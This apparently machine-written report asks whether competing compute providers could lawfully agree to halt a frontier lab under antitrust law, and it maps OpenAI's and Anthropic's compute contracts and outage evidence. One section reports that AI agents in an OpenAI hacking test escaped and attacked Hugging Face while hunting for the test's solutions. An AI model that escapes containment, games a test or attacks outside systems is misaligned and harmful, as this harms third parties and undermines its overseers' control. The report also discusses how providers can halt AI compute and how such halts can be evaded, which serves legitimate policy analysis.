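# Multi-cloud AI and antitrust: could competing compute providers lawfully halt a frontier lab together?

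## Compute providers, joint halts and the antitrust rules they meet

Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, rent much of their computing power from compute providers. These are large general clouds, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, and specialist firms that rent out AI chips by the hour and offer little else. A lab usually buys from several providers at once, so one provider that cuts it off may stop only part of its work. Stopping all of it may require several providers to act together. But the providers compete with one another, and courts are especially suspicious of agreements among competitors not to supply a customer. Antitrust law, which protects competition between firms, determines whether rival providers could lawfully agree to halt a lab whose systems had become dangerous.

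### What a provider supplies

A provider's main product is access to accelerators, chips (mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs) that do the arithmetic of machine learning many operations at a time. CERRE's *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, calls this specialised power "accelerated compute". A large cluster also needs a large supply of electricity, cooling, and a network fast enough for thousands of chips to work as one machine. Storage holds the training data, the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the finished model) and the checkpoints, copies of the weights that a lab saves during training. The lab's engineers and software use all of this through an account, a set of identities and permissions that lets them start machines and open files.

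The account matters most for a halt, because a provider can close it without touching the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to control AI chips, describes how a provider can already suspend a customer's accounts, restrict its allocation of accelerators, or refuse to deploy a model. Cloud providers routinely use these controls. The survey also notes that a customer can avoid them by moving to another provider, particularly one in a less regulated country, and that they don't reach computers the customer owns.

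Labs use this equipment both to train models, through long computations, and to serve them, which means running the finished models to answer users' requests (also called inference). *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes frontier training as a few large labs running a few very long computations, and serving as a high volume of small requests, many of them sent by software. The same providers supply both. If a provider shuts down the cluster used for a training run, the run is interrupted, though the lab can resume from its last checkpoint if it finds a comparable cluster elsewhere. A model in service exists as many copies, so a provider that shuts down the copies on its own machines does not affect the rest. The boundary between training and serving has also blurred because, as Ansari notes, some ways of getting more out of a finished model, such as sampling many answers or letting it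 reason for longer, can use as much compute as a small training run.

### Three kinds of halt

A lab can pause itself by stopping its own training runs or withdrawing its own model. Because it holds the accounts, its decision applies on every cloud it rents from. In a single-provider halt, one provider decides on its own to suspend the lab's workloads, and only the work on that provider's machines stops. In a joint halt, two or more competing providers suspend the same lab under a common understanding.

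A halt is joint only if the providers have an understanding to act together. If three providers read the same news on the same morning and each closes the lab's accounts for its own reasons, those are three separate halts, although the providers may have trouble convincing a court of that. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of the legal means for interrupting AI systems, explains that many actors share control of such a system, and that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. This problem makes a joint halt attractive.

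A joint halt by compute providers is easily confused with a pause agreement among labs or a government order to stop. In a pause agreement, labs agree among themselves to stop or slow their own development, and the providers need not be involved. A government order can also bypass the providers. On June 12, 2026, as Perez recounts, the US Commerce Department used an export-control directive to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality. That order was addressed to Anthropic and did not involve its suppliers.

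### The incident of July 2026

The question became pressing in July 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) escaped from a test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. In its first disclosure, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said the agents attacked because they were looking for the test's solutions, and it credited Hugging Face's security team with detecting and stopping the attack. According to Perez, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test took part. Hugging Face did not know where the agents came from when it stopped them.

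OpenAI's technical report of August 26 describes how the lab halted its own work. The agents had reached the internet on July 8 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. An alert from OpenAI's monitoring led to the discovery on July 19, and responders began stopping the test runs five to six hours later. On July 25 OpenAI stopped all training and inference of the research model chiefly responsible and of models derived from it. On July 29 it shut down another checkpoint of the same family, which it had found in the meantime. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by reward for success at tasks), slowed its broader development and paused work on its next model, Astra.

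No public record shows that a compute provider helped contain the attack. OpenAI's report names Hugging Face, the security firm CrowdStrike, and JFrog, which makes a software package that the agents had exploited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists its own repairs, outside forensic specialists and a report to law enforcement. Modal, a cloud company, is the only provider that has published an account. The agents hijacked a customer's application on Modal's machines and used it as a launchpad. Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* maintains that its platform was never compromised and describes no step to stop the agents. The lack of any recorded provider involvement is a little surprising, because OpenAI's report makes clear that at least part of the affected research infrastructure ran in a public cloud, so some provider could have acted. It may have helped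 privately. The only outside review, by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, cannot settle the matter because OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains. The containment began on July 19, and the evidence for how it was done is OpenAI's own account.

So the events of July 2026 raise the question of joint halts but are not an example of one. OpenAI was willing to stop and, once it understood what was happening, able to. A joint halt would matter if a lab was unwilling to stop, had lost control of its own accounts, or misjudged the danger. Misjudgment is plausible, since on June 27 OpenAI's responders had traced suspicious activity to the same kind of test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

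The public debate has focused on the labs rather than their compute providers. In late July more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked the US government to support the development of tools for slowing AI progress if that should become necessary. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that experts behind the statement reasoned that a company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that labs in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits to development, and acknowledged that some of this might need a waiver of antitrust restrictions. Most legal commentary since then, including Holland & Knight's, has therefore dealt with pause agreements among labs. The providers'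 position has to be worked out from the same law, which fits their case imperfectly.

### Supplier, rival and investor at once

The fit is poor partly because antitrust analysis starts by classifying the parties' relationship as horizontal (between competitors) or vertical (between a supplier and its customer). Courts are much harsher on horizontal agreements. Several of the largest providers compete with the labs they supply, so their relationship with those labs is both horizontal and vertical.

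Google sells cloud computing and develops the Gemini models, which compete with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Ramzanali (2026), Microsoft designs some of its own chips, has the second-largest cloud and operates its own AI models; Amazon has the largest cloud and also offers models. All three have also invested in AI labs. *Cloud and Competition Policy* (Weber and Levesque, 2025) reviews a study of these companies' partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies. By ProMarket's reading, Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's in Anthropic were in effect tied to spending on the investor's cloud, and OpenAI at one point threatened antitrust action over such terms. SpaceX, which has its own AI lab, also sells compute to Anthropic, according to State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026).

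Suppose Google and Microsoft agreed to suspend Anthropic. They would be two suppliers refusing a customer, but because both also develop AI models, they would also be two rivals depriving a competitor of something it cannot work without. Google would be damaging a company in which it has invested, which is some evidence that it did not plan to profit from the lab's absence. That evidence is far from conclusive if Google's own models stood to gain the lab's users. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) warns of a related conflict of interest, in which an AI company that moves into applications degrades or denies service to the software firms that build on its models. A cloud provider faces the same temptation when it supplies a lab whose models compete with its own.

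A specialist GPU cloud with no models of its own has less to gain from a lab's outage, and its safety reasons for a halt would probably be easier to believe. But it competes with the other providers for customers, so an agreement with them would still be horizontal.

### The US rules

The main statute is the Sherman Act of 1890, whose Section 1 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Read literally, that would cover almost any commercial contract, but the Supreme Court has long confined it to unreasonable restraints. The section applies only to concerted action, meaning conduct that rests on an agreement between separate firms, so a provider that acts wholly on its own cannot violate it.

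Courts decide whether an agreement is unreasonable in two main ways. Under the per se rule, they treat some kinds of agreement as illegal without examining the reasons for them or their effects. Holland & Knight lists price fixing, market allocation, bid rigging and output restrictions (agreements among competitors to produce less than they otherwise would). Under the rule of reason, a court looks at the particular restraint, its history and the reasons for it, and weighs its harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Plenty of cooperation among rivals passes this test. PYMNTS's *Competitor Collaborations In the Age of AI* (2026) lists compute pooling and safety initiatives as kinds of collaboration that can promote competition.

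The choice between the two tests often decides the case. Holland & Knight expects that a safety justification would probably not save a pause agreement if a court classed it as a naked output restriction, meaning one whose sole purpose was to limit production. The firm adds that the form of the agreement matters a good deal, and that a promise to slow down together looks far worse than a promise to fund safety research together while each lab sets its own timetable.

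A joint halt by providers differs from a pause agreement, in which the parties limit themselves, because the providers act against someone else, who has probably not consented. It would most naturally be called a group boycott, an agreement among firms not to deal with a target. The argument about output still applies, but for a different reason, since a lab without compute produces less. A joint halt also has a single large victim with lawyers and a strong reason to sue, whereas the customers who lose from a pause agreement are scattered and may each lose little.

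Section 2 of the Sherman Act covers what one firm does alone, without any agreement with others. It prohibits monopolisation and attempted monopolisation, but only if the firm has monopoly power or is dangerously close to having it. Even a dominant firm is generally free to choose its customers, with narrow exceptions under refusal-to-deal law. The Brookings commentary expresses doubt that US antitrust law would do much even about a platform that denied service to its own rivals. A halt by a single provider therefore carries much less antitrust risk than a joint one, though the provider's contract with the lab may create other risks.

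Four kinds of plaintiff can enforce these rules. The Justice Department can bring civil suits and, for per se violations, criminal charges, with prison terms of up to ten years for individuals. The FTC can challenge the same conduct under its own statute, which prohibits unfair methods of competition. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, and most states have their own antitrust statutes. The Clayton Act of 1914 also lets any private party sue if an antitrust violation has injured its business or property.

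A private plaintiff that wins recovers three times its proven loss (treble damages), plus legal fees. If a joint halt cost a lab $1 billion, the judgment would be $3 billion. The lab could collect all of it from any one participant, and under the Supreme Court's decision in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), that participant could not make the others contribute. A small provider that joined a halt alongside Microsoft and Google would therefore risk owing the full amount. The lab would first have to show that its loss resulted from reduced competition, not merely from the interruption of a service.

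Damages are awarded years later, however, and a halt might be meant to last only days. The Clayton Act also lets a private party seek an injunction, including a preliminary one while the case is pending, so the lab would probably first ask a judge to order the providers to restore service.

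## How frontier labs spread their work over several providers

Until January 2025, a single provider, Microsoft, could have stopped most of OpenAI's work. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI agreed to rent computing power only from Microsoft's cloud, Azure, which ran both its training and its products. By November 2026, OpenAI had contracts with at least seven providers. Anthropic had by then signed dozens of contracts, including large ones with six providers, and was leasing more equipment that it would run itself.

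### How OpenAI left its exclusive deal

OpenAI once had to rent all its compute from Microsoft's Azure, and Microsoft was the only cloud company that could resell OpenAI's models. Microsoft gave up the exclusive right to supply compute first, exchanging it in January 2025 for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could rent new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declined to supply it. OpenAI began renting from Google later that year. In October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its for-profit company, Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal too, and OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of Azure services.

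The resale right lasted until April 27, 2026. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026), Microsoft gave up the right and in exchange stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from the OpenAI products it resells. This allowed Amazon and other clouds to sell the models. This matters for a halt because a cloud that resells a model usually runs copies of it on its own machines, so each new reseller is one more place where the model stays in service.

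OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so estimates of the size of its contracts rely on its suppliers' filings and company announcements. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), from the market newsletter AIStockWire, puts the total at $730.4 billion. Oracle accounts for about $300 billion, Microsoft for $250 billion, and CoreWeave (a specialist GPU cloud) and Cerebras (a chipmaker that also rents out its machines) for $42.4 billion between them. That leaves about $138 billion for Amazon. These are face values, and some are maximums that OpenAI may never reach.

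### Anthropic's suppliers

Much more is public about Anthropic, which filed a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, 2026, and listed on the Nasdaq in November. The Indian Express's *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource* traces the supply relationships back to 2023, when Amazon and Google agreed to invest a combined $6 billion in Anthropic, which spent much of that money on their clouds. Microsoft joined them in November 2025 and SpaceX in May 2026. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* puts the original Azure commitment at $30 billion, and by the time of the prospectus it had grown to at least $44.9 billion.

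The table below lists the main contracts of Anthropic and OpenAI. The Anthropic rows follow Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which took the terms from the prospectus. Most of the OpenAI sums come from AIStockWire, and Dina (2026) reported the newest contract on November 16 in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*. TPUs (tensor processing units) are Google's AI chips, and Trainium is Amazon's.

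| Lab | Provider | Date or term | Size | Chips | Exclusivity | Running in November 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft Azure | Commitment of October 2025 | $250 billion | Mainly Nvidia GPUs | Sole source of compute until January 2025 | In part |
| OpenAI | Oracle | 2025 | About $300 billion | Nvidia GPUs | None reported | In part |
| OpenAI | Amazon (AWS) | November 2025, enlarged February 2026 | About $138 billion | Nvidia GPUs, Trainium | None reported for compute | In part |
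| OpenAI | Google Cloud | 2025 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None reported | Yes, amount undisclosed |
| OpenAI | CoreWeave and Cerebras | From 2025 and 2026 | $42.4 billion together | Nvidia GPUs; Cerebras's own chips | None reported | In part |
| OpenAI | TensorWave | November 2026, for six years | 457 megawatts | AMD MI455X | None reported | No, starts in 2027 |
| Anthropic | Amazon (AWS) | May 2026 to April 2036 | At least $110 billion | Trainium among others | None reported | In part |
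| Anthropic | Google | April 2026 to July 2033 | At least $114.5 billion | TPUs | None reported | In part |
| Anthropic | Google and other TPU suppliers | Delivery 2028 to 2031 | $125–150 billion (estimate) | TPUs | None reported | No |
| Anthropic | Broadcom (equipment leases) | Five-year leases | About $161.2 billion | TPUs | None reported | In part, more from 2027 |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | May 2026 into 2029 | Up to $120.5 billion | Nvidia GPUs | None reported | In part, full capacity due December 2026 |
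| Anthropic | Microsoft Azure | November 2026 to May 2033 | At least $44.9 billion | Nvidia GPUs | None reported | Just starting |
| Anthropic | Nscale | Into 2033 | Up to $44.6 billion | Nvidia GPUs | None reported | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic | Lambda | Into 2034 | About $41.3 billion | Nvidia GPUs | None reported | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic | AMD (hardware supply) | First capacity in 2027 | Expected to exceed $20 billion | AMD MI450 | None reported | No |

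Published totals for Anthropic's future compute spending vary widely. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives $542 billion to $567 billion, based on the October prospectus. Tom's Hardware added up the deals named in the same document and got roughly $800 billion. An amended prospectus in November gave about $900.9 billion. According to AIStockWire, that figure includes contracts signed after September 30 and an estimated $451.2 billion in payments on leases that had not yet begun. Because these totals cover future spending, they don't show how much computing capacity Anthropic had when it filed.

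### Signed contracts and running machines

Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* reports that about $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion, or about 8 percent, fell due within twelve months of September 30. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

The industry also measures data centres by the electricity they draw. Two people familiar with Anthropic's plans told The Indian Express that the lab would have more than 3.5 gigawatts this year, roughly what all the homes in Chicago use, and aimed to double that in 2027. The investment firm InterCapital lists up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon and about 3.5 from Google and Broadcom, so those agreements alone could total more than twice what Anthropic expected to have this year.

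Labs may never receive some of the capacity they have contracted for. ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct* reports that OpenAI should get its first TensorWave machines in the first half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028. Shortly before that deal, TensorWave lost a separate Texas campus, where it had planned to lease up to 650 megawatts, because it and the developer missed the closing deadline. Anthropic's contract with Lambda carries a similar risk, since either side can cancel $34.9 billion of it if Lambda does not secure the lease on the facility in time.

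A halt in November 2026 would therefore involve fewer companies than the table suggests. For Anthropic, the main ones would probably be Amazon, Google and SpaceX, with Microsoft's new capacity just starting. Outsiders don't know how much of the lab's work each provider handles. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic gives no split by chip or in gigawatts and treats its compute as one shared resource for training, research and serving. Anthropic does disclose that less than a third of its first-half compute bill went on serving customers, and most of the rest on training, research and internal use. A provider that suspended Anthropic could therefore interrupt a good deal of development work without customers noticing at first, though the effect would also depend on which tasks the lab was running there.

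Some of this compute is also moving away from the cloud providers. Forlini describes a programme called Anthropic Direct, under which outside partners secure the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment. Anthropic expects the programme to take a growing share of its investment. OpenAI is similarly leasing a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's energy company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). A cloud provider can halt a lab's work quickly and reversibly by closing its customer account. A landlord or equipment lessor may have no such account to close, though it can cut the power or repossess the machines if the lease allows it.

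### Labs that own their computers

Google, Meta and xAI run most of their AI work in data centres that they or their parent companies control. Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs. xAI belongs to SpaceX and uses the group's large clusters in Memphis. A halt by outside providers would leave most of these labs' work untouched, so a joint halt would mainly affect labs like OpenAI and Anthropic.

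Even companies with their own compute rent some from others. AIStockWire counts $65.2 billion of signed compute contracts for Meta, and Cape Fear Advisors (2026) mention in *Adding It Up* that Google rents capacity from SpaceX. SpaceX thus supplies two of xAI's competitors, and Google both buys compute from SpaceX and competes with it to sell compute to Anthropic.

### Why labs buy from several providers

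Frontier labs use several providers mainly because no one provider has had enough chips to sell. Late in 2025, according to The Indian Express, Anthropic was running out of computing power. It then signed dozens of contracts, some of them with former cryptocurrency miners and data-centre startups, and considered deals for tiny amounts of capacity. Tom Brown, its chief compute officer, said in September 2026 that finding enough compute was "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress".

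Price also encourages labs to commit to several providers in advance. Cape Fear Advisors put CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months at about $40 million per megawatt per year, against $9.7 million to $18.7 million for the five-year contracts they examined. A lab that needed replacement machines after a halt would have to buy at short notice, which is much more expensive than making long commitments to several suppliers. Using several kinds of chip also helps. Anthropic has built software that assigns each job to a suitable chip on one of its clouds, and it told investors that this took "years of significant investment". Work does not move freely between providers, since code tuned for Trainium needs adapting before it runs well on a TPU or a GPU.

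It is harder to judge how much bargaining power a lab gains from having several suppliers. Anthropic says its software reduces its dependence on any single one, but its contracts leave it little freedom to switch when one asks too much. Observer's *Dario Amodei's $518 Billion Bet Gives AI's Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026), drawing on an earlier draft of the prospectus, reports that Anthropic either cannot cancel roughly 80 percent of its obligations or must pay them whether or not it uses the capacity. It can end its minimum commitments to Amazon and Google only if the supplier commits a material breach and fails to fix it, but from early 2027 either side can end the SpaceX contract on 90 days' notice. If a provider suspended Anthropic, the suspension might itself be a material breach. That could free Anthropic from tens of billions of dollars in future payments, which gives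 the provider a financial reason to hesitate.

Forlini reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are both its suppliers and its competitors, might put their own compute needs first and could learn about Anthropic's business from what it rents. A lab that fears a competitor will leave it short of chips has good reason to rent from that competitor's rivals.

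Customers also push labs to use several providers, because many large companies prefer to buy a model through the cloud where they already keep their data. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Anthropic's model, Claude, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. Using several providers also helps protect a lab against outages. When a fault in Amazon's Virginia data centres took down many well-known services in October 2025, Claude reportedly stayed available.

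### Providers as shareholders

Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic. After Anthropic's listing, Amazon held 14.7 percent and Google 13.7 percent, worth about $159 billion and $147 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* adds that Amazon would own about 23.8 percent if it converted all its notes into shares, which an ownership cap currently prevents. Microsoft's percentage is not public, but The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) lists it among seven technology companies, including Google and Nvidia, that together bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the listing.

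Microsoft holds the largest stake in OpenAI of any compute provider. It has invested roughly $13 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI's Future*, and it held about 27 percent after the October 2025 reorganisation. Its share is probably lower now because OpenAI has since issued new shares. Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, part of it subject to conditions.

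None of these investors can stop Anthropic by voting. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that strategic partners mainly hold stock that carries no vote in ordinary matters. The founders' company has 50.1 percent of the general voting power, and a trust meant to be financially disinterested can choose a majority of the board. A provider's leverage over Anthropic therefore comes from the machines it supplies.

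The providers' ownership stakes in the labs matter more as evidence of motive, and that evidence is mixed. Amazon would lose money as a shareholder if a halt damaged Anthropic, but Amazon and Microsoft also own parts of OpenAI, which might gain Anthropic's customers.

### Competition policy and the cost of leaving

The Federal Trade Commission published its study of the cloud companies' partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic in January 2025, before most of the new contracts existed. Its staff found that the investments came with commitments to spend on the investor's cloud, shares in the labs' equity or revenue, and some rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. They warned that such terms could make it costlier for a lab to change provider, limit other developers' access to compute and talent, and give the provider sensitive information about the lab. They did not accuse any of the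 companies of breaking the law. They were concerned about labs' dependence on one provider, which would also make a halt by a single provider effective.

The EU's Data Act, whose main provisions took effect in September 2025, addresses the same dependence more directly. It lets a cloud customer leave on no more than two months' notice and requires the provider to help with the transfer. From January 12, 2027, providers may no longer charge for switching, including for moving data out of their cloud (egress fees). If a customer uses two clouds side by side, its provider may still pass on the actual cost of moving the data.

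The UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in July 2025 that competition in cloud services was not working well. It found that fewer than 1 percent of customers switched provider each year, and blamed egress fees, technical incompatibility and, in Microsoft's case, software licensing. It recommended investigating whether Amazon and Microsoft should face special conduct requirements. The OECD's 2025 papers on cloud computing and AI infrastructure raised similar concerns about lock-in.

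All of this helps customers move between providers, which makes them harder to halt, but the rules probably did little to produce the contracts in the table. The Data Act protects customers in the EU, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sign most of their large contracts in the United States. Egress fees are also trivial at this scale. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about four terabytes, which would cost about $360 to move at a typical list price of nine cents a gigabyte. Minimum spending commitments, the work of adapting software to other chips and the shortage of available machines are much bigger obstacles to switching, and the rules do little about any of them.

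They matter to a joint halt more for what they show about the authorities' aims. Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic have spent years trying to stop cloud providers from locking in customers. Providers that agreed to suspend the same lab would close off the alternatives this policy was meant to keep open, and they would have to explain their agreement to the agencies that wrote the policy.

### The subscribers' suit over Azure exclusivity

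OpenAI's old dependence on Azure has also led to an antitrust case. In October 2025 a group of ChatGPT subscribers filed a proposed class action against Microsoft in a California federal court. Law360's *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025) summarises their claim that Microsoft inflated prices by forcing OpenAI into a deal to buy compute only from Microsoft. In the *Bryant et al v Microsoft Corporation complaint*, the subscribers allege that Microsoft created a shortage of compute for its own profit, that OpenAI kept its prices high even after the Chinese lab DeepSeek set off a price war, and that the exclusivity ended when OpenAI obtained compute from Google. According to TechRadar, their main economic argument is that restrictions on compute limited OpenAI's output and raised the cost of its services.

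Microsoft asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to dismiss the case or send it to arbitration. At a hearing in April 2026, it argued that the subscribers' injury was indirect and speculative (Miller 2026, *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed*). In September, Pitts refused to order arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim. *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* (Dreid 2026) reports that result but not the judge's grounds, which determine how far the ruling reaches.

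If the judge dismissed the claim because the injury was indirect, the ruling would do little to protect providers that halted a lab. The subscribers bought from OpenAI and had no contract for compute with Microsoft. Since *Illinois Brick v. Illinois* (1977), federal antitrust law has generally denied damages to people who did not buy directly from the company that broke it. A lab buys its compute directly from its providers, so this objection would not apply to its claim.

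A ruling that the subscribers had failed to connect scarce compute with higher prices would help providers somewhat more. A lab suing over a joint halt would similarly have to show that having fewer machines reduced output and that the reduced output weakened competition. The lab could probably prove the first steps from its own records within days, whereas the subscribers had to infer them from outside. The subscribers were also challenging an exclusive supply contract, a vertical agreement that courts usually judge under the rule of reason, while a joint halt would rest on a horizontal agreement.

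## What keeps running when one provider stops

Whether a single-provider halt stops anything depends on how much capacity the lab has left and how much the work needs. If the lab's total capacity before the halt is 1, its capacity at time t afterwards is

C(t) = 1 − H + R(t)

where H is the combined share of the providers that have halted and R(t) is the replacement capacity that the lab has obtained by then. A workload that needs at least m stops only while C(t) is below m. R(t) starts at zero and tends to grow, so a halt that works on the first day may fail a month later.

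The formula is crude because it treats all capacity as interchangeable and counts only computing power. A lab also depends on log-in systems and network services, which it may buy from other companies.

### An invented lab

A hypothetical lab rents 40 percent of its capacity from provider A, 25 percent from B and 20 percent from C, and keeps the other 15 percent in its own data centre. A large training run needs 30 percent of the total in a single cluster. A mass service needs 50 percent but can run across any number of sites. The lab also runs one separate copy of a finished model, which needs only a few servers. The table assumes that each site is one cluster, that the lab can move work freely among its remaining sites, and that it has not yet found replacement capacity.

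| Who halts | Capacity left | Large training run | Mass service | One running copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| B | 75% | Continues if the service shrinks | Continues if the run stops | Continues |
| C | 80% | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| B and C | 55% | Continues if the service shrinks | Continues if the run stops | Continues |
| A and C | 40% | Stops | 10 points short | Continues |
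| A and B | 35% | Stops | 15 points short | Continues |
| A, B and C | 15% | Stops | 35 points short | Continues |
| A, B, C and the lab itself | 0% | Stops | Stops | Stops |

The claim that no single provider can stop a lab is false for this training run. A can stop it alone, because no other site is big enough to hold it. The claim is true for the mass service, which falls below its minimum only if A halts together with B or C. The single copy can keep running in the lab's own data centre even if all three providers halt, so a complete halt would also need the lab's consent or a government order.

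The lab also decides which work to give up. If B halts, the lab is 5 points short of what the training run and the service need together, and it can cover the shortfall by shrinking the service by a tenth. It could do this even if B halted because the training run alarmed it.

The 50 percent minimum is also somewhat flexible, because a lab can ration a service. *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026) reports that Anthropic, short of capacity last spring, raised prices and kept tightening its usage limits, then loosened them as soon as it announced a deal to rent machines from SpaceX. The minimum may be lower still, because only a modest share of Anthropic's compute spending goes to serving customers. If the invented service needed only a third of the lab's capacity, it would survive the loss of both A and B.

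### Evidence from outages

No provider appears to have deliberately suspended a frontier lab, so the closest evidence comes from accidental outages. That evidence is imperfect because an outage affects many customers at once and the provider tries to end it quickly.

On June 12, 2025, Google Cloud lost much of its ability to authorise requests. A faulty policy update with blank fields crashed the system that checks each request. The data had spread worldwide "within seconds", according to Google's explanation, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025). ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, found in its *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025) that Google could still identify users but could not determine what they were allowed to do. The main incident lasted about three hours. The service that runs AI models for customers took about seven and a half hours to recover fully, while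 rented machines that were already running were unaffected, according to the copy of Google's log in Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025).

VentureBeat reported that Anthropic saw higher error rates on Claude that day, that some OpenAI users could not log in, and that developer tools such as Replit had problems. Amazon's cloud, including its service for running AI models, stayed up. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI described a complete shutdown.

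Cloudflare was hit harder. It runs a content-delivery network, which carries traffic between websites and their visitors, and Workers AI, a service that runs models for customers. *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025) explains that many of its products failed for 2 hours and 28 minutes because an internal data store relied partly on another company's cloud. Every request to Workers AI failed because the service used that store for its configuration and routing. Cloudflare had recently removed a second storage provider while redesigning the system, and its many sites around the world all needed the same store.

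Amazon's outage that October lasted longer, about fourteen and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to a software fault that erased the internet address of a database service in Northern Virginia. Many other Amazon services depended on that database. Servers that were already running kept working, but for hours customers could not start new ones. Some got an "insufficient capacity" error even though the machines existed, because Amazon's management software had lost track of them. Some customers elsewhere could not sign in to their accounts. Customers who kept copies of their database in other regions could still use those copies.

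One detail of Amazon's account matches the capacity formula. During the outage, its load balancers, which distribute requests among servers, wrongly took working servers out of service. An affected application saw more connection errors only if its remaining servers could not carry the load.

The disruption to AI services did not match the labs' compute contracts. Michigan Public's *Outage at Amazon Web Services disrupts websites across the internet* (2025) lists the companies behind ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, among those that reported disruption. Sayer (2025) quotes Perplexity blaming an "AWS operational issue". Yet OpenAI did not sign its large compute contract with Amazon until the following month, and Claude reportedly stayed available even though it relied heavily on Amazon's machines. ChatGPT probably depended on Amazon for some smaller service, directly or through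 a supplier. A list of the companies that rent accelerators to a lab can therefore omit a company whose failure would cut off the lab's users.

Another example came in November 2025, when Cloudflare's systems failed for a few hours and took ChatGPT offline. Lawler's *Cloudflare explains Tuesday's outage that temporarily took down ChatGPT* attributes the failure to a faulty query in a system for limiting bot traffic. A company that delivers web traffic can thus interrupt a widely used service without supplying the accelerators that run it. But such an outage only stops users from reaching the model through that route, and the lab's training runs and internal copies can continue.

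### Providers that depend on one another

The clearest recent case of an outage that may have spread between providers came on September 3, 2026, when Claude, ChatGPT and Grok all had outages on the same morning. Grok belongs to SpaceXAI, the SpaceX business formerly called xAI. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its Memphis compute centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic rents machines there. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* reports that Grok's outage lasted 3 hours and 37 minutes. Claude's higher error rates lasted from about 6:30 to 9:16 a.m. Pacific time, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*.

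The evidence doesn't show that one provider brought down all three labs. Anthropic blamed an unspecified infrastructure issue and did not say whether it was connected to Memphis. OpenAI blamed a routing error, which it fixed in about half an hour, though it recorded more errors later. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found no demonstrated common cause. If the Memphis failure did affect Claude, it caused errors for under three hours without shutting down the whole service, roughly as the formula predicts for a supplier with a modest share.

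Subcontracting can make a lab's suppliers look more independent than they are. If a provider serves a lab with machines rented from another company, the lab's work is spread less widely than it appears from its contracts. Nothing public indicates that Google uses the machines it rents from SpaceX to supply Anthropic.

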